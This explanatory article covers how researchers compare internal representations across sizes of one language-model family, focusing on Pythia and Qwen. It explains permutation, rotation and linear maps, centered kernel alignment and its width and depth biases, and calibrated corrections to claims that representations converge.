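# Aligning internal representations across model sizes within one family

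## What is compared when a small and a large model are aligned

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers usually release language models as a *family* of networks that share a design and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The networks are trained mostly on the same data but have different numbers of parameters, the weights adjusted during training. Aligning two members of a family means matching their internal representations to identify which state of the large model corresponds to a given state of the small one. In AI, "alignment" more commonly means making a system's goals agree with people's, which is a separate subject.

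Pythia is the standard model family for this comparison. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its eight models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text (about 300 billion tokens) in the same order, so size is almost the only thing that varies.

| Pythia model | Layers (depth) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 1024 |
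| 1.0B | 16 | 2048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4096 |
| 12B | 36 | 5120 |

Depth and width do not increase uniformly across the Pythia sizes. The 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and the same width as the 1.4B model. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) keeps Pythia as an older-generation reference and relies on six sizes of the newer Qwen2.5 for comparisons within a family. Pythia still offers a public record of exactly which data each model was trained on and when.

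### The parts of a model

All these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The length of the vector is the model's *width*, and the number of layers is its *depth*. Each layer reads from the vector through a linear map, computes an update, and adds it back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the *residual stream*. Its value at a given layer for a given token is an *activation*.

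Most layers contain a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector (typically four times as long), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each number in the longer vector, after the nonlinearity, is a *neuron*. The 1.4B Pythia model has 8192 neurons in every layer.

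A *feature* is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input, such as the text being in French. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises a common explanation, superposition: the model represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network trained to separate these features. It turns an activation x into a much longer code c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training keeps all but a few entries of c at zero. A decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, which has one direction for each entry of c. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models. Its dictionaries for the dense models,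 which use all their weights on every token, have sixteen entries for every coordinate of the residual stream, and only 50 or 100 of them are active at a time.

Each model in that collection needed its own SAEs. Aligning models of different sizes could allow SAEs to be reused, and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports moving them and other interpretability tools between members of a family. Small models also take less compute to study, but they can stand in for large models only to the extent that the two correspond. Alignment might also help with merging models, or with using a trained large model to initialise a small one, as Yenugula (2026) does with Pythia in *Wiring Beats Blending*.

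### Two matrices over the same inputs

The comparison starts by running both models on the same n inputs and recording the activations at one chosen layer of each. The small model gives a matrix X with n rows and d_x columns, and the large model gives a matrix Y with n rows and d_y columns. For the 410M and 1.4B Pythia models, d_x is 1024 and d_y is 2048. Corresponding rows of X and Y belong to the same input, and because the models share a tokenizer, this can hold token by token. Since the rows already match, the difficulty is in matching the columns.

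Nothing in training makes column 7 of X resemble column 7 of Y, and the same would be true of two training runs of a single size. The weights start out random, and the numbering of the coordinates doesn't affect what a model computes. Swapping neurons 7 and 300, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. The residual stream has even more freedom, because the whole space can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match.

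### The ladder of maps

Anyone comparing X with Y therefore has to decide which differences to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual choices as groups of transformations. We assume for now that the widths are equal, and look for a matrix A and a constant vector b such that XA + b = Y.

The strictest constraint requires A to be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it only reorders the coordinates. A looser constraint allows any rotation or reflection, which can mix coordinates but must preserve every distance and angle between inputs (AᵀA = I). Researchers often also allow one overall change of scale. The loosest constraint allows any invertible matrix, which can stretch and shear the space and so change distances and angles. Adding the shift b makes the map affine.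 Every permutation matrix is a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is an invertible linear map, so representations that can be aligned under one constraint can also be aligned under any looser one.

One argument for allowing any invertible linear map when aligning representations is that the next linear layer could undo it, so the network as a whole would behave identically. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues against allowing general linear maps and proposes a score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), that ignores only rotation and overall scale. One reason it gives is that if there are more coordinates than inputs, some linear map will carry almost any representation exactly onto any other, so an exact match is uninformative. Another is that a general linear map changes the course of training.

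The usual way to keep overfitting from inflating the score is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others. Even then, a good score from a more flexible map is weaker evidence that the representations are similar. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models and found that measures that preserve geometry, or the responses of single units, separated different kinds of model more sharply than unconstrained linear prediction did.

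A two-dimensional example shows how the rungs differ. Suppose a small model gives four inputs the activations a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (0, 5) and d = (1, 5), which are the corners of a tall, thin rectangle. A second model might have any of the following four activation patterns for the same inputs.

| Second model's a, b, c, d | Permutation | Rotation | Linear or affine map | Same nearest neighbours |
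|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (5, 0), (5, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (−4, 3), (−3.4, 3.8) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 5), (10, 5) | no | no | yes | no |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 5), (0, 6) | no | no | no | yes |

In the first row, the second model only swaps the two coordinates. In the second, it rotates the rectangle by about 53 degrees, which reordering the coordinates cannot reproduce. In the third, it multiplies the first coordinate by ten. The distance from a to b grows tenfold while the distance from a to c does not change, so no rotation fits, even with a change of scale, but a linear map fits perfectly. In the fourth, only d moves. An affine map always takes a rectangle to a parallelogram, and these four points do not form one, so no affine map fits.

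The last column is about neighbours and does not fit on the ladder. The stretched rectangle passes the linear test even though a's nearest neighbour has changed from b to c. When d is moved, the pattern fails every test on the ladder, but each input keeps its nearest neighbour. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in X that are also among its k nearest in Y, averaged over inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for the way network size inflates similarity scores and found that real image and text models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not agree in the same way.

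### When the widths differ

Two models of different sizes in a family rarely have the same width, so the strict kinds of alignment usually can't be applied. The 410M model has 1024 residual coordinates and the 1.4B model has 2048, so a one-to-one pairing leaves 1024 of the larger model's coordinates without a partner. A rotation matrix is square, so it can't map between spaces of different widths either.

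For rotations, one can simply add 1024 columns of zeros to the smaller matrix and rotate the padded version, as Wu and colleagues do. For permutations, Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, turned the matching into a transport problem. Each of the d_x neurons in one network has a weight of 1/d_x to distribute among the d_y neurons in the other, each of which must receive a total of 1/d_y. The best plan minimizes the difference between the responses of matched neurons, averaged according to the weight moved between them. When the networks are equally wide, the best plan is an ordinary one-to-one matching. When one is twice as wide as the other, every neuron in the narrow network has to split its weight between at least two neurons in the wide one. Khosla and Williams show that letting each neuron pick its best partner instead can make a wide network look similar to unrelated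 narrow ones: two three-neuron networks with nothing in common can both score a perfect match with the same six-neuron network.

A linear map can connect models of different widths, but the direction then matters. When it maps 1024-dimensional activations into a 2048-dimensional space, its outputs span at most 1024 dimensions, so a map from the large model to the small one can succeed where the reverse map cannot.

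### Which coordinates mean something

A one-to-one match is worth looking for only if the individual coordinates mean something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say a vector has a *privileged* basis when the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinates. MLP neurons have one because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, the vector becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, one cannot rotate the neurons and keep the same network. Swapping the two coordinates, however, gives (0, 1) whether it happens before or after ReLU. Yenugula makes the same point about GELU, the smoother function in Pythia's MLPs. Neurons can therefore be reordered but not mixed, so the permutation rung is the natural one for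 them.

No such function acts on the residual stream. According to *ARO* (2026), rotating the stream leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged if the network uses RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its overall size; the older LayerNorm depends slightly on the coordinates. The residual coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, but in trained models they are not quite. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model of width 1280 had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. Randomly rotating the activations removed the pattern. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well, so the special axes look like a by-product of training that the model does not need.

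They provisionally suspected that the cause was Adam, the optimiser that trained the model, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) adds support. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but a general rotation does. In one matrix-fitting test, a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same answer to within rounding error. Adam can therefore push features towards the axes, but it doesn't favour one axis over another. Even if a residual coordinate is special in one model, its index doesn't show which coordinate, if any, corresponds to it in the other.

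### What "a shared coordinate system" could mean

Calling two sizes of one family "aligned" can mean several different things. It can mean that they share axes, so that single neurons or features in one model have identifiable partners in the other. A weaker claim is that they share only a shape, so that the same inputs lie at the same distances and angles after a rotation that allows for the larger model's extra width. A still weaker claim is that they share linear content, so that a linear map can predict one model's activations from the other's on inputs it was not fitted to. Or they may share only neighbourhoods, so that inputs close together in one model are also close together in the other.

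Two representations can also be called aligned when a readout learned on one works on the other without refitting. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, call this sharing coordinates and distinguish it from sharing neighbourhoods. They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages that shared their deeper grammar. Translated sentences came to have similar neighbourhoods, but a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off an activation) trained on one language did not work on the other, however much data the model saw, unless the training text included sentences that mixed the two. Both languages were in the same model, so their activations had the same width. The test cannot be applied directly between a 410M and a 1.4B model, because a probe with 1024 weights does not fit a vector of 2048 numbers. The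 nearest equivalent is to fit a single map between the models on ordinary text, then use it to transfer probes and features without refitting each one.

These readings may be less independent than they look. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if an affine map relates two networks exactly at two successive layers, and the task actually uses the nonlinearity on every axis in between, then the individual axes must also match, up to order and scale. They must match for the same reason that neurons can't be rotated, which is that a misaligned axis would bend the activations in the wrong place and no affine map could straighten them afterwards. But the theorem concerns plain layered networks, and how well it applies to real model families depends on how close to exact the linear maps between sizes are.

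## Centered kernel alignment between models of different width

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two models relate the same inputs to one another, so the models can differ in width. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* adapted it to neural networks from earlier work on kernel methods. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it one of the most widely used measures of its kind.

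### Computing the score

The first step is to centre the activation matrices X and Y by subtracting each column's mean. Without this step, a large constant offset in the activations would make all inputs look alike in both models.

The next step is to compute two tables of similarities, called Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the small model's activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when the two activations point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite directions. K and L are both n by n, even though the models differ in width.

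To compare the tables, one multiplies each entry of K by the corresponding entry of L and adds up the products. Dividing the sum by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which began as a statistical test of whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so the last step normalises it:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

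Lu and colleagues interpret CKA geometrically as the cosine of the angle between the two centred n-by-n tables, with each table treated as a single long vector.

With dot products as the similarity, there is an equivalent form that never builds the n-by-n tables:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is, up to a constant, the covariance between one coordinate of the large model and one of the small. The numerator therefore adds up squared covariances over every pair of coordinates, so there is no need to match coordinates between the models. This form also takes much less computation and memory when there are many inputs. For 64,000 tokens, K would have about four billion entries, while YᵀX for Pythia 410M and 1.4B has about two million. One can replace the dot product with another similarity, such as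 a Gaussian function of distance, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that this made little difference in most experiments, and the linear version is the usual one.

Rotating the small model's activations replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ = I. The new Gram matrix is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the score doesn't change. The same holds for reordering coordinates, flipping their signs or padding the activations with zeros. Multiplying all the activations by one nonzero constant doesn't change the score either, because the constant cancels in the ratio, but stretching a single direction generally changes it.

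Among the four rectangle patterns from the previous section, the swapped and rotated copies have a CKA score of exactly 1. The copy stretched tenfold along one side scores only about 0.28, although a linear map fits it perfectly. The copy with one displaced corner scores about 0.98, although no affine map fits it exactly. We therefore can't infer from a high or low CKA score whether an exact affine map exists.

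### Why not ignore every linear map?

The main alternative to centered kernel alignment in 2019 was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the result.

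A measure with this invariance, such as CCA, is uninformative when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs, because a linear map can then turn almost any representation into any other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that the measure must then give two such representations the same score against any third. With 1000 inputs and 2048 coordinates, it could not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

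Language models largely escape this problem, because they produce an activation for every token and tokens are plentiful. It returns when researchers keep only one activation per sentence or prompt. The paper's other argument does not depend on sample size, and it concerns how much each direction counts. The first principal component of a representation is the direction along which its activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance along X's i-th component, and uᵢ the list of the n inputs' positions along it, rescaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

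CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

A common version of CCA is the same double sum without the λ and μ, divided by the smaller width. It weights a direction that is nearly all noise as heavily as the direction that separates most of the inputs. The paper argues that this discards real information, because networks with different random starting weights develop similar large components.

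One test compared the measures on ten copies of a 10-layer image network, trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, the test used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA matched layers with the same index 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA variants. The gap was much smaller for transformer encoders, where every measure found the right layer more often than chance and one version of CCA was among the best. CKA's large advantage in layer matching therefore comes from convolutional image networks and is weaker evidence about language models.

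### What the weighting does

Weighting by variance has a drawback, which an example with three inputs illustrates. The small model has one coordinate, with values 1, 0 and −1 for the three inputs. The large model has two, with activations (1, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). Every coordinate already has mean zero. The large model's first coordinate is identical to the small model's, so the large model contains everything that the small model represents.

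YᵀX has entries 2 and 0, so the numerator is 4. XᵀX is 2. YᵀY has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √40, about 6.32. CKA is therefore 4 / (2 × 6.32), or about 0.32. The score is low because the large model's second coordinate, which singles out the middle input, has three times the variance of the first. Rescaling the second coordinate can change the score greatly, even though the first remains an exact copy of the small model's representation.

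| Second coordinate multiplied by | CKA | Variance of small model predicted from large | Variance of large model predicted from small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 100% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 100% | 0.3% |

CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance. If the large model has a high-variance direction that the small one lacks, the score falls, even when a linear map can recover the small model's representations perfectly from the large model's. Sharing a single high-variance direction also raises the score, even if the models agree on little else. For example, suppose that in each model one direction carries half of the variance and ten equal directions share the other half. If the models agree perfectly on the high-variance direction and are unrelated on the other ten, CKA is 100/110, or about 0.91.

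High variance is also a poor guide to what a network uses. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) cut an image network at one layer and joined the halves with a linear map that started as the identity. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between the activations on its two sides while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. Activations that they had mapped between separately trained networks had an average CKA of around 0.9. Even if the CKA between two sizes of a language model is only moderate, the large model may therefore be able to use the small one's activations after a suitable map.

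### Maps across sizes

Researchers usually compute CKA for every layer of one model against every layer of the other and plot the results as a heatmap. If the models built up their representations in the same order and at the same pace, the highest values would lie along the diagonal.

Pythia 410M and 1.4B are the cleanest pair for comparing widths, since both have 24 layers and differ only in width. Yenugula ran them on 500 sequences of 128 tokens and found an average CKA of 0.883 between layers with the same index. Against an untrained 410M model, the average was only about 0.06, so training produces nearly all of the similarity. Correcting for CKA's finite-sample bias changed almost nothing.

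The score is much worse at telling layers apart. Layers from about 4 to 22 all score close to 1.0 with one another across the two models, while the first few layers and the last one score lower with them. Only three of the 1.4B model's 24 layers (12.5%) have their best match at the same index in the 410M model, and random guessing would average one. Pairs of layers with different indices still average 0.695, mostly because more than half of them fall in the middle band. Yenugula therefore treats CKA as evidence of a coarse correspondence between early, middle and late layers, and relies on linear maps for anything finer.

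Larger Pythia models show a similar pattern, except in the middle layers of the 2.8B model. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models with the 6.9B model, using the versions trained on deduplicated text. The early layers were very similar at every size. Brown and colleagues suggest that these layers all turn awkward tokens into more useful units, such as by joining the pieces of a compound word. The middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models also resembled those of the 6.9B model. The middle layers of the 2.8B model did not, and they were just as unlike those of every other Pythia model with a billion or more parameters. The family's benchmark results would not have predicted this, since performance improves steadily with size.

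The 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2, which Meta trained partly to imitate larger Llama models, have widths of 2048 and 3072. Their bias-corrected CKA, measured on 10,000 text samples at nine evenly spaced layers in each model, averages about 0.6 across all 81 pairs of layers and peaks at 0.91. Four pairs of similar-sized models from different families, such as Gemma 2 2B with Qwen2.5 1.5B, average between 0.05 and 0.11 and peak at about 0.2. The Llama peak is less impressive than it looks because it falls at the first layer of both models, where a shared tokenizer and similar token embeddings would produce a high score before either model had done much computation. The last layers score almost as high, at 0.89. The large contrast with other families rests on a single Llama pair, and models from different families differ in data, tokenizer and design all at once.

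### Why the middle layers look alike

Researchers first found large blocks of near-identical CKA scores within single image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained image classifiers of many widths and depths and used CKA to compare the layers within each one. In the bigger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation. Narrower networks developed the same block when they had less training data, so the block depends on a network's size relative to its data. Inside the block, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing that component from the activations nearly eliminated the block.

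When one component dominates both representations, the other terms in the CKA formula become negligible, and CKA reduces to (u₁ · v₁)², the squared cosine between the two leading components. The score then depends almost entirely on whether the same inputs stand out along each layer's dominant direction.

A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced the dominant component to a small group of images with unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different starting weights. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the block in all three networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

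Language models also have very large activations, but their size varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and a 7B OLMo model. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models need hundreds of components to explain as much.

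In the image networks, two training runs had blocks in similar places, but CKA between the blocks was very low because different images dominated each one. But the middle layers of Pythia 410M and 1.4B score near 1.0 with each other. If a dominant component is responsible, the same tokens must dominate it in both models, which is a real but narrow similarity. This might also explain the odd 2.8B model. Its dominant direction may respond to different tokens, which would lower its CKA with the other Pythia models even if everything else matched.

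In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the role of large activations in two sizes of Qwen3, the 1.7B base model (28 layers, width 2048) and the 4B model (36 layers, width 2560). The middle block of their CKA map averages 0.98, and layers 1 to 15 of the small model all best matched layer 6 of the large one. Yet the 4B model solves 83% of the problems in a standard mathematics test and the 1.7B model solves 24%, although some of that gap may come from the 4B model's extra training after pretraining.

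In both models a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, with the largest at about 50 times the median. Yang and colleagues removed the top 1% of coordinates from each model, 20 from the small one and 25 from the large, and recomputed the map. The best matches moved closer to the diagonal, so the large coordinates had obscured some of the correspondence between layers. But layers 16 to 26 of the large model were still not the best match for any layer of the small one, and the two models' final layers scored only 0.38 against each other.

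Large coordinates don't always blur the map. The same paper compares two 1.5B models with the same architecture and a common lineage, whose largest coordinates are 32 and 40 times the median. Their map has a clear diagonal, which averages 0.983, compared with 0.684 for the two Qwen3 sizes. Corresponding layers in the 1.5B models are probably close enough to copies that each layer still matches its counterpart better than the layers next to it.

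Some researchers now routinely remove outlying coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which uses CKA to compare a language model's activations on clean and altered text, first drops the five coordinates with the highest variance. But these coordinates carry some useful information. Yang and colleagues also trained the 1.7B model to imitate the 4B model's activations at every layer, and it scored only 11% on the mathematics test. When they left the largest coordinates out of the training target, the score fell to 6%.

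## How width, depth and the choice of measure distort similarity scores

Two representations with nothing in common can still get a high CKA score if the activation vectors have many dimensions and the inputs are few. Searching many layers for the best match raises the score further. Both effects grow with model size, so larger models in a family can look more alike than smaller ones even when they aren't.

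### Width

Suppose the activations in X and Y are independent white noise with variance 1 in every direction. The true covariance between any coordinate of X and any coordinate of Y is then zero, but the covariance measured on n inputs almost never is. Gröger and colleagues prove that its expected square is 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares, about two million of them for Pythia 410M and 1.4B, so the errors cannot cancel.

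In the unscaled form of the formula, the numerator ‖YᵀX‖²_F comes to about n·d_x·d_y. In the denominator, XᵀX has d_x diagonal entries of about n and roughly d_x² other entries whose squares average about n, so ‖XᵀX‖²_F is about n·d_x·(n + d_x). The same holds for Y. Dividing gives the score that pure noise receives:

CKA ≈ √(d_x d_y / ((n + d_x)(n + d_y)))

For widths of 1024 and 2048, the formula gives about 0.73 with 500 inputs and 0.02 with 64,000. The next table shows its values for three pairs of Pythia models.

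| Pythia pair | Widths | Noise score, 500 inputs | 5000 inputs | 64,000 inputs | Layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M and 160M | 512, 768 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 72 |
| 410M and 1.4B | 1024, 2048 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 576 |
| 6.9B and 12B | 4096, 5120 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1152 |

With 500 inputs, someone who replaced every activation with random numbers would still see similarity climb from 0.55 to 0.90 as the models grew.

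High-dimensional random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two different inputs' representations is small compared with the dot product of one input's representation with itself. Both n-by-n Gram matrices therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which alone makes them resemble each other.

Width also inflates scores when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share a random signal, each with independent noise added. If the signal supplies half of the variance in each, the true CKA is 0.25. But with the number of inputs fixed, the measured score approaches 1 as width grows. For 1000 inputs, the same kind of estimate as above gives about 0.63 at a width of 1000 and 0.85 at a width of 4000.

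Unlike white noise, real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the width that matters is the number of directions that carry substantial variance. If the variances along the principal components are λᵢ, one can replace d in the noise formula with (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals d when all the variances are equal. For a representation with half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over ten others, this effective width is only about 3.6, and unrelated activations of that shape would score below 0.01 on 500 inputs. This bias should therefore be smaller in models whose middle layers have one dominant component, although that component distorts their scores as described in the previous section.

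Other measures have different chance levels. Gröger and colleagues find that Procrustes similarity, which measures how well the two models' representations match after the best rotation, also rises with width for unrelated data. For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level with k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1024 inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two models' rankings of the distances between inputs, stays near zero for unrelated data.

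Among the within-family results, this bias has little effect on Yenugula's Pythia comparison, which used 64,000 activations. Noise would add only about 0.02 to its average score, but could have added far more if the comparison had used only one activation from each of its 500 sequences. The Llama 3.2 comparison used 10,000 text samples. With that many samples, white noise at the two models' widths would score about 0.20, so the study's bias correction was worthwhile.

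### Depth

Researchers who don't know which layers correspond often score every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the highest score. The maximum of many noisy scores tends to exceed their average, and deeper models have more layer pairs to score. The smallest pair of Pythia models in the table has 72 layer pairs, and the largest has 1152.

Gröger and colleagues bound how much taking the maximum over layer pairs can inflate a similarity score. If unrelated layers have an average score μ and their scores rarely exceed it by much more than σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), for some constant C. This holds even when the scores are correlated, as those of neighbouring layers are. Going from 72 to 1152 pairs raises the bound on the excess over μ by about 28%, so the number of layers matters less than the spread of the scores. In practice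 the width and depth biases combine, because deeper models are usually wider too, and greater width raises the chance-level score of each layer pair.

Comparing layers chosen in advance, such as those at the same relative depth, avoids the depth bias. Averaging over all layer pairs also avoids it, but the average is hard to interpret when most of the pairs were never expected to match.

### Correcting the scores

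Debiased CKA removes most of the width bias with a change to the formula. First, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ as usual, without centring the activations, and set every diagonal entry to zero. This drops the comparison of each input with itself, the source of the inflation. Then replace HSIC by an estimate whose expected value is correct at any sample size:

HSIC_u = [S + T_K T_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

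Here S is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of K and L, and T_K and T_L are the sums of all entries in K and L. R is the sum, over all inputs, of the input's row total in K times its row total in L. The terms with T and R do the centring. When HSIC_u replaces HSIC in all three places in CKA, unrelated representations score about zero, and sometimes slightly below it.

This formula is specific to CKA and does nothing about the choice of the best layer. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It estimates the chance level by destroying the pairing between the two models' inputs:

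1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, which puts the large model's activation for one input beside the small model's activation for another. Compute the score again, and repeat with 200 different shuffles.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including s, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

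A perfect score stays at 1. A raw score of 0.80 becomes about 0.23 if τ is 0.74, but stays at about 0.80 if τ is 0.02.

To calibrate the maximum over a grid of layers, one applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the whole grid and records its maximum. Step 3 then uses these maxima. Gröger and colleagues show with simulated noise that if one instead calibrates each layer pair separately and then takes the maximum, the result still rises with the number of layers. The full procedure takes little compute for CKA because shuffling only rearranges an already computed Gram matrix. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per layer pair.

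The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same passage are not, because their activations resemble one another. Shuffling single tokens breaks up this structure and can set the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the grouping, such as moving whole blocks. A positive calibrated score is also weak evidence when the models come from one family, because it shows only that they are related in some way, which most people would already expect of two models trained on the same text.

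### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

These corrections matter most for claims that models become more alike as they grow. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between image and language models rose with the models' scale.

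Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1024 images and their captions. They compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with five groups of image models, making 204 pairs. For each pair, they took the best score over all layers, as the original work had. The ratio of width to number of inputs ran from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level varied greatly between pairs. They correlated each measure with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

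| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend mostly disappeared for the global measures, which compare the whole layout of the inputs, but hardly changed for shared neighbours. In the debiased CKA row, the raw score already corrects for width, so most of the remaining correlation of 0.65 probably came from choosing the best layer pair.

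Gröger and colleagues still found some global similarity. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but the calibrated global scores did not rise steadily with scale. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is also well above zero, so "largely disappears" is more accurate than "disappears".

They then tested whether models that agree on which inputs are neighbours also agree on how far apart those inputs are, using a version of CKA with a narrow Gaussian similarity, which counts only inputs that are very close together. The raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. The models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are close, with no detectable agreement on their exact distances.

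On this basis they propose the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but models can share neighbourhoods without having the same overall geometry.

None of these 204 comparisons is between two sizes of one language model. The BLOOM models differ in size, but each is compared only with image models. The loss of the global trend is therefore not evidence against the high CKA between Pythia sizes. The paper also includes one test within families, using the DINOv2 and AugReg image models. With the number of images fixed at 1024, the calibration threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88). This confirms that width bias affects real models within a family, but it doesn't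 show whether language models within a family converge as they grow.

### Close neighbours and overall layout

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models and found that they agreed much more on the overall layout of their representations than on close neighbours. This seems at first to be the opposite result.

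They started from representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each model, they averaged the activations over the tokens of a sentence at the second-to-last layer, and measured the distance between two sentences as one minus the correlation between their averages. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance and correlated the ranks across models. To focus on neighbours, they kept the same ranks but counted a pair only if one sentence was among the other's k nearest in at least one of the two models.

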